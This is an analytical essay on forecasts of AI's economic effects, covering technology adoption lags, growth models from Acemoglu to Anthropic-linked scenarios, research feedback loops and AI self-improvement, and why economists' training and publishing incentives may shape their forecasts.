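Adoption lags have become shorter, and Comin and Hobijn found that the decline began long before computers. Fink and colleagues put the lag at 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 15 years for those invented after 2000. The second figure looks too high, since their table includes only two technologies from after 2000, 3G and 4G, and the lag for 3G is 7 years.

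But solar power and electric cars spread slowly, although both are fairly recent. They needed new factories and equipment, whereas the internet could at first use existing telephone lines. AI that people use through a browser resembles the internet in this respect. AI that lifts patients or fits pipes will need robots, which, like electric cars, require new factories and equipment.

These averages can't be used to predict how long AI will take to raise growth in the United States, though they are often quoted that way. They cover many poor countries, and rich ones usually adopted technologies much earlier. They also leave out the time between adoption and higher productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in America in 1882, the year the table gives for its invention, so the American adoption lag was about zero, but the productivity surge began 37 years later. AI chatbots reached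 much of the world within months, but that speed is no better a guide to when they will raise output.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest current version of the argument in an essay they have since restated in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect AI to have profound effects, comparable to those of electricity, but over decades.

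*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages: the invention of new methods, their application in products, early adoption, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of products through society. Examples in Narayanan's slides include language models as an invention, a code editor with built-in AI as a product, and people making simple apps as early adoption.

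Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A model can do well in its developer's tests and still fail as a product. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Batabyal's (2026) summary of the essay gives the example of a tool from the medical-records company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. Adaptation can take longest because it often requires many people to agree. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

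Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that news about AI's abilities should hardly affect forecasts of its impact. Many readers liked their essay more after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, which the two found odd because their forecast never depended on AI progress stalling. They argue that a breakthrough, or AI that improves itself, shouldn't count against the forecast either, because the main obstacles to AI's impact are outside the AI and a better design won't remove them.

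This argument has considerable merit, but it makes the thesis hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call their claim very weak, almost a tautology, and say its core is a view of how technology affects society rather than a particular forecast. They also say the limits on AI ought to lie outside the technology itself, so part of the slowness they expect is a choice they recommend. Governments and firms racing each other might choose differently.

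Critics dispute the inference that AI's effects will stay slow because they start slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The essay also claims that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, because AI needs real-world experience to improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions a possible reply, that AI trained to be superb at programming might pick up general skills and then need much less experience elsewhere. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but if it did, AI's abilities could advance much faster than its use, and firms would be adopting something much more capable than early electric motors were.

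### How widely firms use AI

In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of all American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. AI Frontiers had reported in May 2026, also from Census Bureau data, that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors used AI, but that figure was probably out of date.

Even the higher figure is weak evidence about productivity. A firm where one manager drafts letters with a chatbot and an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI both count as users. Individuals may also have access to a tool without using much of it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, almost a year after their release. Usage rose sharply only when ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically.

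Working hours are a better measure than users. Generative AI assisted about 3.35% of American working hours in 2024, and we can ask what would follow if that share grew as electricity's did. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve,

share = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)),

in which *b* sets the speed. Electricity's rise from 5% of factory power in 1899 to 50% in 1919 gives a *b* of about 0.147. The same curve then predicts 81% for 1929, and the real figure was nearly 80%. Starting from 3.35% in 2024, AI at electricity's pace would assist about 8% of working hours in 2030 and half of them in about 2047.

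In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' median forecast of 10.1% for 2030 implies slightly faster adoption than electricity had. In the rapid scenario, they expected adoption to run at about two and a half times electricity's pace until 2030, but slower than electricity's after that. They seem to think that even very capable AI would soon have been adopted wherever adoption is easy.

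This calculation is rough because it compares a share of horsepower with a share of hours, and an hour with some help from AI may be almost the same as an hour without it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the S-curve stops fitting once the measure includes how intensively people use a technology. Still, if AI follows electricity, the surge will come in the late 2040s, and people with short timelines need a reason to expect it sooner.

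### Could AI do the reorganising?

Their best reason is that AI might fit into existing firms, whereas factories had to change to use motors because their buildings suited shafts and belts. An AI that could do an accountant's whole job would read the same emails and use the same software, so the firm could take it on much as it takes on a new employee. Where some redesign was necessary, the AI could do much of it. AI Frontiers suggests that AI, unlike steam or electricity, could also handle compliance paperwork and speed up regulatory approvals.

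The Connecticut mill's motor was also a direct replacement, which is why so little changed. But the motor saved only on power, a small part of a mill's costs, while AI that replaced an accountant would save a salary. Direct replacement could therefore matter far more with AI, provided that it can do the entire job. If it can do only 80% of the job, the firm still has to reorganise, deciding who does the rest and who checks the result.

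New firms that start with AI can also avoid the problem because they have no old system to replace, just as the best electric factories of the 1920s were new buildings. They need far less capital than a factory did, so they could undercut older rivals within a few years.

Law and liability would still slow adoption even if AI became much more capable. According to AI Frontiers, a hospital that wants AI to read scans must deal with medical-device rules, malpractice law, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards, and American law has no clear answer to who pays when the software misses a tumour. AI could write an application in a minute, but the board would still take its usual time to decide. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who treat AGI as a way to clear up everything untidy in human institutions. Many delays exist because people want different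 things, which more capable AI wouldn't change.

Radiology is the usual example of a job that survived AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. So a hospital can adopt AI eagerly without needing fewer radiologists. This is weaker evidence about AI that could do everything a radiologist does, because a hospital with such a system would have little use for 250 separate models.

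Physical work would also slow adoption. A new drug has to be tested in people, and a power station takes years to build no matter who designs it. Software, advertising and much of finance have fewer such obstacles, so AI could spread through them quickly while hospitals and building sites lag behind. Growth in total output would then depend on how much the slow sectors limit the rest.

### Which past cases are comparable?

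Few dispute that AI is a general-purpose technology, but that label tells us less than it seems to about how quickly it will be adopted. David and Wright worry that economists have applied the label to too many things, from the waterwheel to lasers, and only a few of these have good productivity data. Most of what we know about delays comes from electricity and computers, and two cases are not enough to rule out a different pattern for AI.

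How large an effect to expect from AI also depends on which past technology it is compared with. The Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate itself, although AI Frontiers gives it as an example of the usual view that a general-purpose technology raises the *level* of output once, after which growth returns to its normal rate. World income per person has risen more than tenfold since the Industrial Revolution began, according to Fink and colleagues, which is about 1% a year. Growth must have been far slower before then. If incomes had also grown by 1% a year over the five centuries before 1800, people in 1300 would have had less than a hundredth of the income of people in 1800, and they would have starved.

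If AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, we can no longer safely assume ordinary growth. But the Industrial Revolution was slow, so it is poor support for a forecast of the next ten years. Cotton-spinning machines took 117 years on average to reach the countries in Fink's data, and living standards in rich countries took about 250 years to rise twentyfold.

Changes on that scale are also rare. There have been two in roughly 10,000 years, counting agriculture and industry, and that rate alone implies a chance of about 0.2% in any given decade. The estimate is crude, because someone using it in 1750 would have dismissed the Industrial Revolution as it began, and because far more people do research now than at any earlier time. Still, with a base rate this low, the case for short timelines has to rest largely on evidence about AI itself. The technologies that changed the economy most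 took generations to spread. To transform it by 2036, AI would have to do what no earlier technology has done, which is to have effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's while spreading almost as fast as 4G, a technology that changed much less.

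## Why growth models give answers from near zero to 30% a year

Past technologies are too few and too varied to show how much AI will raise growth, so economists also use models, which turn assumptions about AI into a growth rate. Published results range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to about 30 points. Economists accept most of the arithmetic, but they get different results because they disagree about how many tasks AI will take over, how much the remaining tasks will hold back output, how hard new ideas are to find, and how quickly people can build the machines.

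### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which shows how to add up small cost savings across an economy. If a task makes up 10% of the economy and becomes 5% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same resources. For AI, this gives

gain in total factor productivity (TFP) = share of output affected × average cost saving.

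Acemoglu takes the share of work exposed to AI as about 20%, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. For the cost saving, he uses experiments in which AI helped people with writing and customer service, and cut labour costs by 27% on average. Labour accounts for a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. The result is

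0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

This figure is the total gain over ten years, or about 0.07% a year, but it is easily mistaken for an annual rate. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) made this point about an early draft, which gave 0.71%, and added that a gain of 0.71 percentage points in annual TFP growth would be plausible. AI Frontiers compares the same 0.71% with Korinek and Suh's growth of 18% a year and calls the difference 25-fold, but it is about 250-fold when both are annual rates.

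Acemoglu thinks even his figure may be too high. The experiments tested AI on tasks with clear steps and easily measured success. Diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers is harder for AI to learn, because the work depends on context and nobody can immediately tell whether it was done well. When he allowed for this, the draft's estimate of the ten-year gain fell to less than 0.55%.

The formula works well for small changes, but its numbers describe early systems. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a system built for one purpose, while a language model can do many kinds of office work with little preparation. The experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. So Acemoglu's result is a reasonable estimate of what that generation of AI would do if firms adopted it cautiously. It is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that can do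 most cognitive work, because he assumes that no such AI will be in wide use within ten years.

### What newer inputs change

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a very similar formula with more recent inputs. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect tasks making up 14% of the work in the American economy, and that people used it about one time in ten when those tasks came up. AI was therefore involved in roughly 1.4% of all work. The 14% is cautious because it comes from data on Claude alone and counts a task at half weight when the AI only assists.

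Korinek and colleagues then describe three scenarios for the start of 2030. They do not present them as forecasts or give them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
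| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's calculation, with AI doing 4% of the work instead of 4.6% and saving 26% of the cost instead of 27%, but it reaches these figures by 2030. The extreme scenario produces a TFP gain about twenty times as large without a new theory of growth, because AI does seven and a half times as much work and the saving on each task is a little over twice as big.

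The assumed speed of adoption is harder to defend than the assumed saving per task. To go from one use in ten to six in ten by 2030, AI would have to spread about five times as fast as electric power did in American factories, assuming the same S-shaped curve. Even the modest scenario requires it to spread about one and a half times as fast. Korinek and colleagues based their starting values for the saving per task on trials and on results at leading firms. A separate estimate from conversations with Claude implied that AI made people about five times as productive on the tasks they brought to it, while the extreme scenario assumes a gain of only a little over twofold.

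GDP rises by more than TFP in these scenarios because firms buy more equipment to do the work that AI takes over. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues put the normal capital stock at about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra capital would be worth almost two years of GDP. The country would have to acquire nearly all of it in three and a half years, which would take more than half of GDP every year on top of ordinary investment. They deliberately assume that capital responds more strongly than past saving would suggest, since much of it would be computers, which foreign investors can finance and firms can install within a year or two. But this much capital would also require power stations and chip factories, and if those were delayed, growth would be well below 15%.

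Growth of 15% also wouldn't last in this model without another source of growth. Korinek and colleagues model AI's effects only on cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers, and leave out rapid progress in robotics. Once AI had spread through nearly all cognitive work, further growth would depend on making it better at the tasks it already did.

Sacher's team used this model to turn the public's expectations of AI into a growth figure of 5.4%. The large role of new capital in the model may help explain why that figure is so much higher than the growth people forecast when asked directly, since few people who imagine AI doing more office work also imagine a building boom.

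### Why the remaining tasks limit output

Adding up savings becomes unreliable when some tasks get much cheaper and others don't. Suppose an economy consists of two equally important tasks, writing software and caring for patients. If AI makes programmers ten times as productive, people will have far more software, but care will be a bottleneck because software can't wash a patient or change a dressing.

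How tight the bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of care relative to software reduces the amount of care people use, relative to software, by only about 5%. With that elasticity, total output is

output = 1 / (0.5/*s* + 0.5/*c*),

where *s* is the amount of software and *c* the amount of care, both equal to 1 at the start. If *s* rises to 10 and *c* stays at 1, output is 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 1.82, a gain of 82%. If software becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and output is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Infinite productivity in half the economy only doubles output.

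The result changes a great deal with the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if one task becomes ten times as productive (today = 1) | Output if it becomes infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | No limit |

Economists don't know the right value for the elasticity. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above one. It may also rise over time, as people find ways around whatever is scarce. A hospital short of nurses can't replace them with software this year, but in ten years it might use better monitoring to send patients home sooner.

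The example also assumes that nobody changes jobs. If programmers could retrain as carers, a tenfold gain in software would raise output by 131%, and unlimited software would raise it fourfold, because everyone could then work in care. Retraining therefore matters for growth as well as for the people who lose their jobs. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030, largely because they can't move quickly into other occupations.

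Bottlenecks also make each further improvement worth less. When workers can move, a tenfold improvement in software cuts its share of all spending from half to about a quarter, so the next 10% improvement adds only half as much to output. AI Frontiers connects this to the economist William Baumol, who showed that sectors where productivity barely rises, such as health care and education, take up a growing share of the economy. This is one possible explanation for why growth stayed steady through two centuries of automation.

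Bottlenecks matter much less as AI takes over more tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no retraining, making half of all tasks free doubles output, making 90% free raises it tenfold, and making 99% free raises it a hundredfold. If AI can do everything, there is no human bottleneck. Cunningham makes this point in *Taking AGI Literally*, where he defines AGI as AI that can do every human task, including physical ones through a robot, and argues that anyone who still sees a shortage of human labour in that world isn't imagining AGI.

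He is right about his own definition, but most forecasts concern something less complete. In the rapid scenario that Karger's team gave economists, AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, so the remaining tasks could still be bottlenecks. Even so, the economists' forecasts look low by this measure. They expect rapid progress to make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. With an elasticity of 0.5, making only a fifth of all tasks free would have the same effect. The comparison is loose, since their main forecast already includes some AI, but it suggests they expect severe bottlenecks, very slow adoption, or losses that offset much of the gain.

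### When firms can build their workers

The models that produce explosive growth change the role of labour. In an ordinary economy, firms can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. In a standard model where labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it.

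If AI and robots can do any job, firms can expand by building more of them. Growth then depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines, and a shortage of people no longer slows it. Trammell and Korinek, in their literature review, describe this as capital that can replicate itself. They also describe capital that improves itself, which is possible when AI does the research too. Doubling the machines then more than doubles output, because there are better ideas as well as more machines, and the next doubling takes less time.

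*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could restore a feedback loop that gradually sped up growth for most of history. Higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began having fewer children, which broke the link between output and population. With AI, higher output could again lead to more ideas, since a richer economy can always buy more computers.

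Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. He took seriously the lack of precedent, the evidence that research is getting harder, and the chance that a few tasks AI can't do would hold back everything else. Because his date is 2100, someone can accept his whole argument and still think transformative AI by 2036 is unlikely.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in it was unwarranted, because they couldn't settle how strictly governments would regulate AI, how tight the physical limits would be, or how fast automation would happen. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious still. They work out which assumptions lead to faster growth but don't predict when it would happen. The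 economists who know these models best mostly say that explosive growth follows *if* AI can replace nearly all labour.

In his own version, Cunningham supposes there are 100 million AIs in 2030, each able to replace a person, and that their number doubles every year. Output could soon double every year too. To address the objection that adoption takes decades, he assumes the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. After five years of doubling, potential output is 32 times its starting level, so closing 3.5% of the gap adds about as much as the whole original economy. On this argument, slow adoption delays the boom by a few years but can't prevent it.

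The weak point is the assumption that potential output doubles every year. A million extra AI architects add little if there is no more steel or cement, so the robots, mines and power supply must double along with the computers. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals will eventually limit growth, but disagrees with the sceptics about how soon.

### The difficulty of finding new ideas

AI could also raise growth by speeding up research. Economists usually describe research with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones, one of the economists behind Anthropic's scenarios:

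new ideas per year = *ν* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*.

Here *R* is research effort, *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and *ν* is a constant. The exponent *λ* shows how much extra effort helps, and is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If *φ* is less than 1, constant research effort produces slower and slower growth.

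A study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that research effort has to grow by about 3.1% a year to raise productivity by 1% a year. Permanently doubling research effort would therefore raise productivity by only about 25% in the long run, after which growth would return to its old rate. Doubling growth permanently would require research effort to keep growing twice as fast.

This explains why research adds so little in Anthropic's scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending is a share of GDP, so in the extreme scenario AI raises it by about a third by 2030. The stock of ideas is then only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. If research stayed that much higher, the stock would end up about 10% larger, but only after decades. The researchers say their estimate is probably too low because it doesn't let new ideas improve the AI itself.

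The outcome changes if research effort rises with the stock of ideas. Suppose a 1% increase in ideas leads to *η*% more research effort, because better technology produces more or better AI researchers. A 1% increase in ideas then raises the number of new ideas per year by *φ* + *λη* percent. Growth fades if that sum is less than 1, is steady if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is more than 1.

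For example, if the sum is 0.5 and the first doubling of the stock of ideas takes a year, the next takes about 17 months and each later one takes longer still. If the sum is 1.5 instead, the second doubling takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. These shrinking intervals add up to less than three and a half years, by which time the equation gives an infinite stock of ideas. In reality, some limit left out of the equation would have to stop the process first.

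With Bloom's figure and no duplication of effort, *φ* is about −2.1, so *η* would have to be above 3.1, meaning that a 1% improvement in technology would have to lead to more than 3.1% more research. That is a demanding condition for the economy as a whole, but not obviously impossible to meet if the extra output could buy any number of artificial researchers.

*contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for dismissing AI's effect on research in a single sentence, when it could be the largest effect. This is a fair criticism of a paper about AI's overall effect on the economy, but it matters less for a ten-year forecast, because new ideas take time to find and use.

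Bottlenecks can arise in research too. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a paper in which Benjamin Jones argues that, even with unlimited intelligence, progress would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and users. Suppose that half of research is thinking and half is experiments that AI can't speed up. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, instant thinking would at most double research effort, which would raise productivity by about a quarter in the long run. Jones concludes that AI able to help with many research tasks would matter more than AI that is brilliant at a few.

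### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI research might be an exception, because many of its experiments run on computers and its ideas seem easier to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies the extent to which better AI speeds up further AI research. It calls this acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without more people or computers.

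They measure the efficiency of AI algorithms by how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. This efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and they estimate that research effort has too. Doubling research effort would therefore eventually double efficiency, while in the whole economy it would raise productivity by about 25%. On these estimates, returns to research are about three times as high in AI as elsewhere, which makes feedback much more likely there.

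For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must make research effort at least triple in turn. The condition is

1 × 6.5 × *r* > 1,

where 1 is the return to research, 6.5 converts efficiency into points, and *r* is the extra research effort from one more point. It holds if *r* is above about 0.15, so each point must make researchers roughly 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

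Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real gain has been at most about 9% a point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after an improvement of about 16 points since early 2025, which is a compounded gain of about 9% a point. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make them about twelve times as productive.

The team stresses how uncertain this is, and other reasonable assumptions change the answer. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as some estimates they cite suggest, the same arithmetic would put the threshold at about 7%, and AI research would already have passed it. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would come to about 4% a point, below both thresholds.

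Nine percent is also an average over the 16 points, and the benefit of each point seems to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, they would have met the 15% condition. So the calculation gives some reason to think that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but it can't rule out that progress will become self-sustaining within a year or two.

Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an acceleration. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, if good ideas ran out faster than the machines improved or if researchers lacked the computing power for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on the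 final training of its models. If all that computing power were already in use, adding a thousand AI researchers would allow few extra experiments.

AI is also likely to improve some parts of a system more than others. Suppose training a model requires two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause spurts of growth, which could look like the start of an explosion. A forecaster who extrapolates from the middle of a spurt will predict too much growth.

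Rapid progress in AI research might also do little for the rest of the economy. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in programming or mathematics, so it could become very good at making AI more efficient without getting much better at running a school or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they accept that a narrow system might discover methods that help everywhere.

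AI research could therefore speed up sharply without growth rising as much. If AI Futures is right that AI will take over AI research in 2027, the share of tasks that AI can do may rise much sooner than Acemoglu or even Korinek's team assumes. But the tasks that AI still couldn't do would limit output as before.

### How fast machines can build machines

Suppose that AI and robots could do every job, so that people were no longer a bottleneck. Growth would then depend mainly on how much of its output the economy invested and how much each unit of capital produced:

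growth = share of output invested / years of output needed to replace the capital stock − depreciation.

In Anthropic's model, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output and wears out at 5% a year. If capital became no more productive, the economy would grow by less than 24% a year even if people invested all output. If they invested half, which is about twice the normal share, growth would be about 9%.

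Capital would almost certainly become more productive if machines could work without people. A factory that now stands idle at night could run day and night, and a computer that did an accountant's job might earn back its price in weeks. But for the economy to grow 30% a year with half of output invested, the capital stock would have to produce output equal to its own value in about 17 months, compared with 42 months now. That is an average across power stations, mines, ports and chip factories as well as computers.

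Local opposition can also block construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also consider whether AI companies could "run out of GDP", with spending on computers outgrowing the economy's ability to pay for it. Faster growth would ease that limit, but investors would have to pay for the computers before the growth arrived.

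Explosive growth is still possible despite these limits, which would matter less over fifty years than over ten. But for growth to reach 30% a year by 2036, AI would have to master nearly all physical work as well as office work, and firms would have to build the robots and their power supply in the time left. Growth of 10% a year would be easier to reach. If half of output were invested, capital would need to be only slightly more productive than it is now. But AI would still have to do nearly every job, or keep taking over new ones fast enough that the tasks left to people never held growth back for long.

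## How training, incentives and social circles shape forecasts

The growth models depend heavily on judgement. The share of tasks AI will master by 2036 is unknown, so a forecaster has to estimate it, and her training, employer and friends may all influence the estimate. Each side often explains the other's views this way. People with short timelines say that economists can't imagine anything missing from their data, and sceptics reply that people at AI companies believe what is in their financial interest.

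A forecaster's incentives or social circle don't show that the forecast is wrong. A woman who sells umbrellas may be right that it will rain tomorrow. But if she says so every morning, you learn nothing from her forecast, and if ten sellers repeat what one wholesaler told them, you have heard only one forecast. So it helps to ask whether the members of a group would have said the same thing if it were false, and how many of them worked it out separately.

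### Does training in economics mislead?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that training in economics makes people reason worse about future AI. He objects first to the words "labour" and "capital". A firm would buy an AGI as it buys a machine, but an AI that could found a company, learn a trade and operate a robot would behave more like a worker. Byrnes thinks economists classify it as capital and so miss what is new about it.

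Byrnes also thinks AGI would disrupt the usual process by which prices settle where supply meets demand. Economists teach that extra workers don't make work run out, because there is always more worth doing, and that products get cheaper as firms make more of them. Both ideas would apply to AGI. Suppose an AI worker brings in $80,000 a year and costs $50,000, so firms build more. If Byrnes is right, the next million would still bring in about $80,000 each but cost only $40,000. The incentive to build would grow with each round, whereas for an ordinary product it shrinks.

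Byrnes also complains that economists treat GDP as a measure of change. If a new technology is cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive, GDP might grow slowly while daily life changes radically. His last complaint, which is more about danger than growth, is that economics courses dwell on trade that benefits both sides, and students stop asking whether a much stronger party would bother to trade.

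Some economists agreed with him in the comments. One said the profession was "brainwashed" into thinking that capital always leads to more productive jobs. Jakub Growiec, a professor of economics, wrote that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool. But economists who comment on LessWrong, a forum with a strong focus on the dangers of AI, are not a representative sample of the profession.

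Other readers disagreed. One pointed out that a market can balance at every moment while prices and quantities keep changing, and that economists study such growth all the time. Shortages of chips and electricity could also slow the building. This reader thought economists leave out AI that starts its own companies because they don't expect it to exist, not because the word "capital" has confused them. Another reader found the essay uncharitable, saying that doubt about superintelligence within a decade is normal across universities and that economists' suspicion of grand claims usually makes them more accurate.

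Byrnes conceded that computer scientists and neuroscientists make the same mistake, and that he might have misjudged some of the economists. He decided the matter wasn't worth much more effort because it was "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are.

His evidence is his own reading and conversations, which is weak support for a claim about a whole profession. The survey by Karger and colleagues is better evidence, and it mostly contradicts his claim. Economists were, if anything, more inclined than superforecasters to expect powerful AI by 2030. Their growth forecast for the 2040s under rapid progress was the lowest of any group, but the superforecasters' was only half a percentage point higher. Training may explain some of the economists' caution about growth, but superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy regardless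 of what they studied, are nearly as cautious. And if Byrnes is right about GDP, a low GDP forecast doesn't show that an economist has missed anything.

### What economists can publish

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, held a workshop at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025 that asked economists to assume a very powerful AI (*Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025*, 2025). Tom Cunningham wrote in his notes that about half the papers in effect studied AI that already exists, despite the organisers' request. He also reported that some participants were afraid of seeming credulous.

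This is one person's impression, and Cunningham wants economists to take the subject more seriously, so he may notice reluctance more readily than others would. The papers may also have focused on existing AI because there is data on it. Still, the economists he described had accepted an invitation to think about transformative AI. If even they worried about looking gullible, economists outside that group probably worry more.

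People outside the profession had not filled the gap either. A few weeks later, Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) listed the complaints he kept hearing at the Curve, another conference where people discussed AI. The first was that the field needs more forecasts of economic impact.

Growiec and Klaus Prettner wrote *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, Growiec says that seminar and conference audiences liked the paper, but seven journals rejected it without sending it to referees. One of them, the futures studies journal *Futures*, replied that the topic was outside its scope.

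When a journal finally sent the paper out for review, the referees complained that its probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replied that they have to be subjective, since there are no past cases of superhuman AI from which to estimate the risk of human extinction, and that his main argument holds for almost any probability.

He suspects that the idea of extinction scares editors away, but he also blames the journals' preference for empirical work. An economist who studies how AI affects accountants has to wait for data, analyse it and get through peer review, and by then accountants are using a different AI. Even an excellent paper of this kind is little help in forecasting 2036. An economist who models an AI that doesn't exist yet has no data, and a referee can always object to that.

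One paper's trouble getting published is weak evidence, because journals reject most submissions and extinction is an unusual subject for an economics journal. One of Growiec's readers had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, and said that work on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. Growiec mentions exceptions, including the NBER's volume and a paper on existential risk by Chad Jones of Stanford in a leading journal. His experience gives some reason to think that economists are more interested in the subject than their journals suggest, but it is weaker evidence of what they forecast.

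In an online discussion, *Why does AGI occur almost nowhere, not even just as a remark*, readers tried to explain why long-range forecasts of the world economy so seldom mention AGI. One suggestion was that journals favour established topics and few economists work on AI. Another was that cautious forecasters have nobody to cite, because no official body endorses AI forecasts as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. A third participant doubted these explanations, because good arguments should have become mainstream quickly. The reply was that good arguments might take time to be accepted, which is plausible, but people also say this in defence of bad arguments.

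### Views that economists keep to themselves

Fear of ridicule could keep economists from voicing agreement as well as from doing research. In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker, a former economist who works with Cunningham at the AI-testing organisation METR, says he knows tenured professors at top-ten departments who privately agree with him. He says talking to economists about AI reminds him of March 2020, when his family laughed at him for flying home from Boston to London in a mask and gloves.

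Becker argues, following Cunningham, that there is more than a 10% chance that AI will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, that this would be an unprecedented shock, and that economists should therefore treat it as urgently as the Second World War or COVID. An economist can accept the first claim and still think that AGI will probably not arrive within the decade. Becker is therefore asking many of his readers to change their priorities more than their forecasts, though his own expectations go well beyond a 10% chance.

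He wants economists to start a "preference cascade". Suppose four of the ten economists in a department think transformative AI may be close, but each will say so only after two others have. All four stay silent, so the department looks unanimous. If two of them speak up anyway, at the risk of being thought cranks, the other two follow. Within a month, opinion in the department seems to have shifted, although all ten economists hold the same views as before.

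Economists can certainly conceal a belief in very fast growth, but Becker gives no number for the professors who agree with him, and the surveys suggest that few are doing so. The Clark Center publishes its panellists' names beside their answers, while Karger and colleagues reported forecasts by group. If concealment were common, the second survey should have found far more belief in very fast growth than the first, and it didn't. The professors Becker has in mind may be too few to change the median, or too busy to spend eight hours on a questionnaire.

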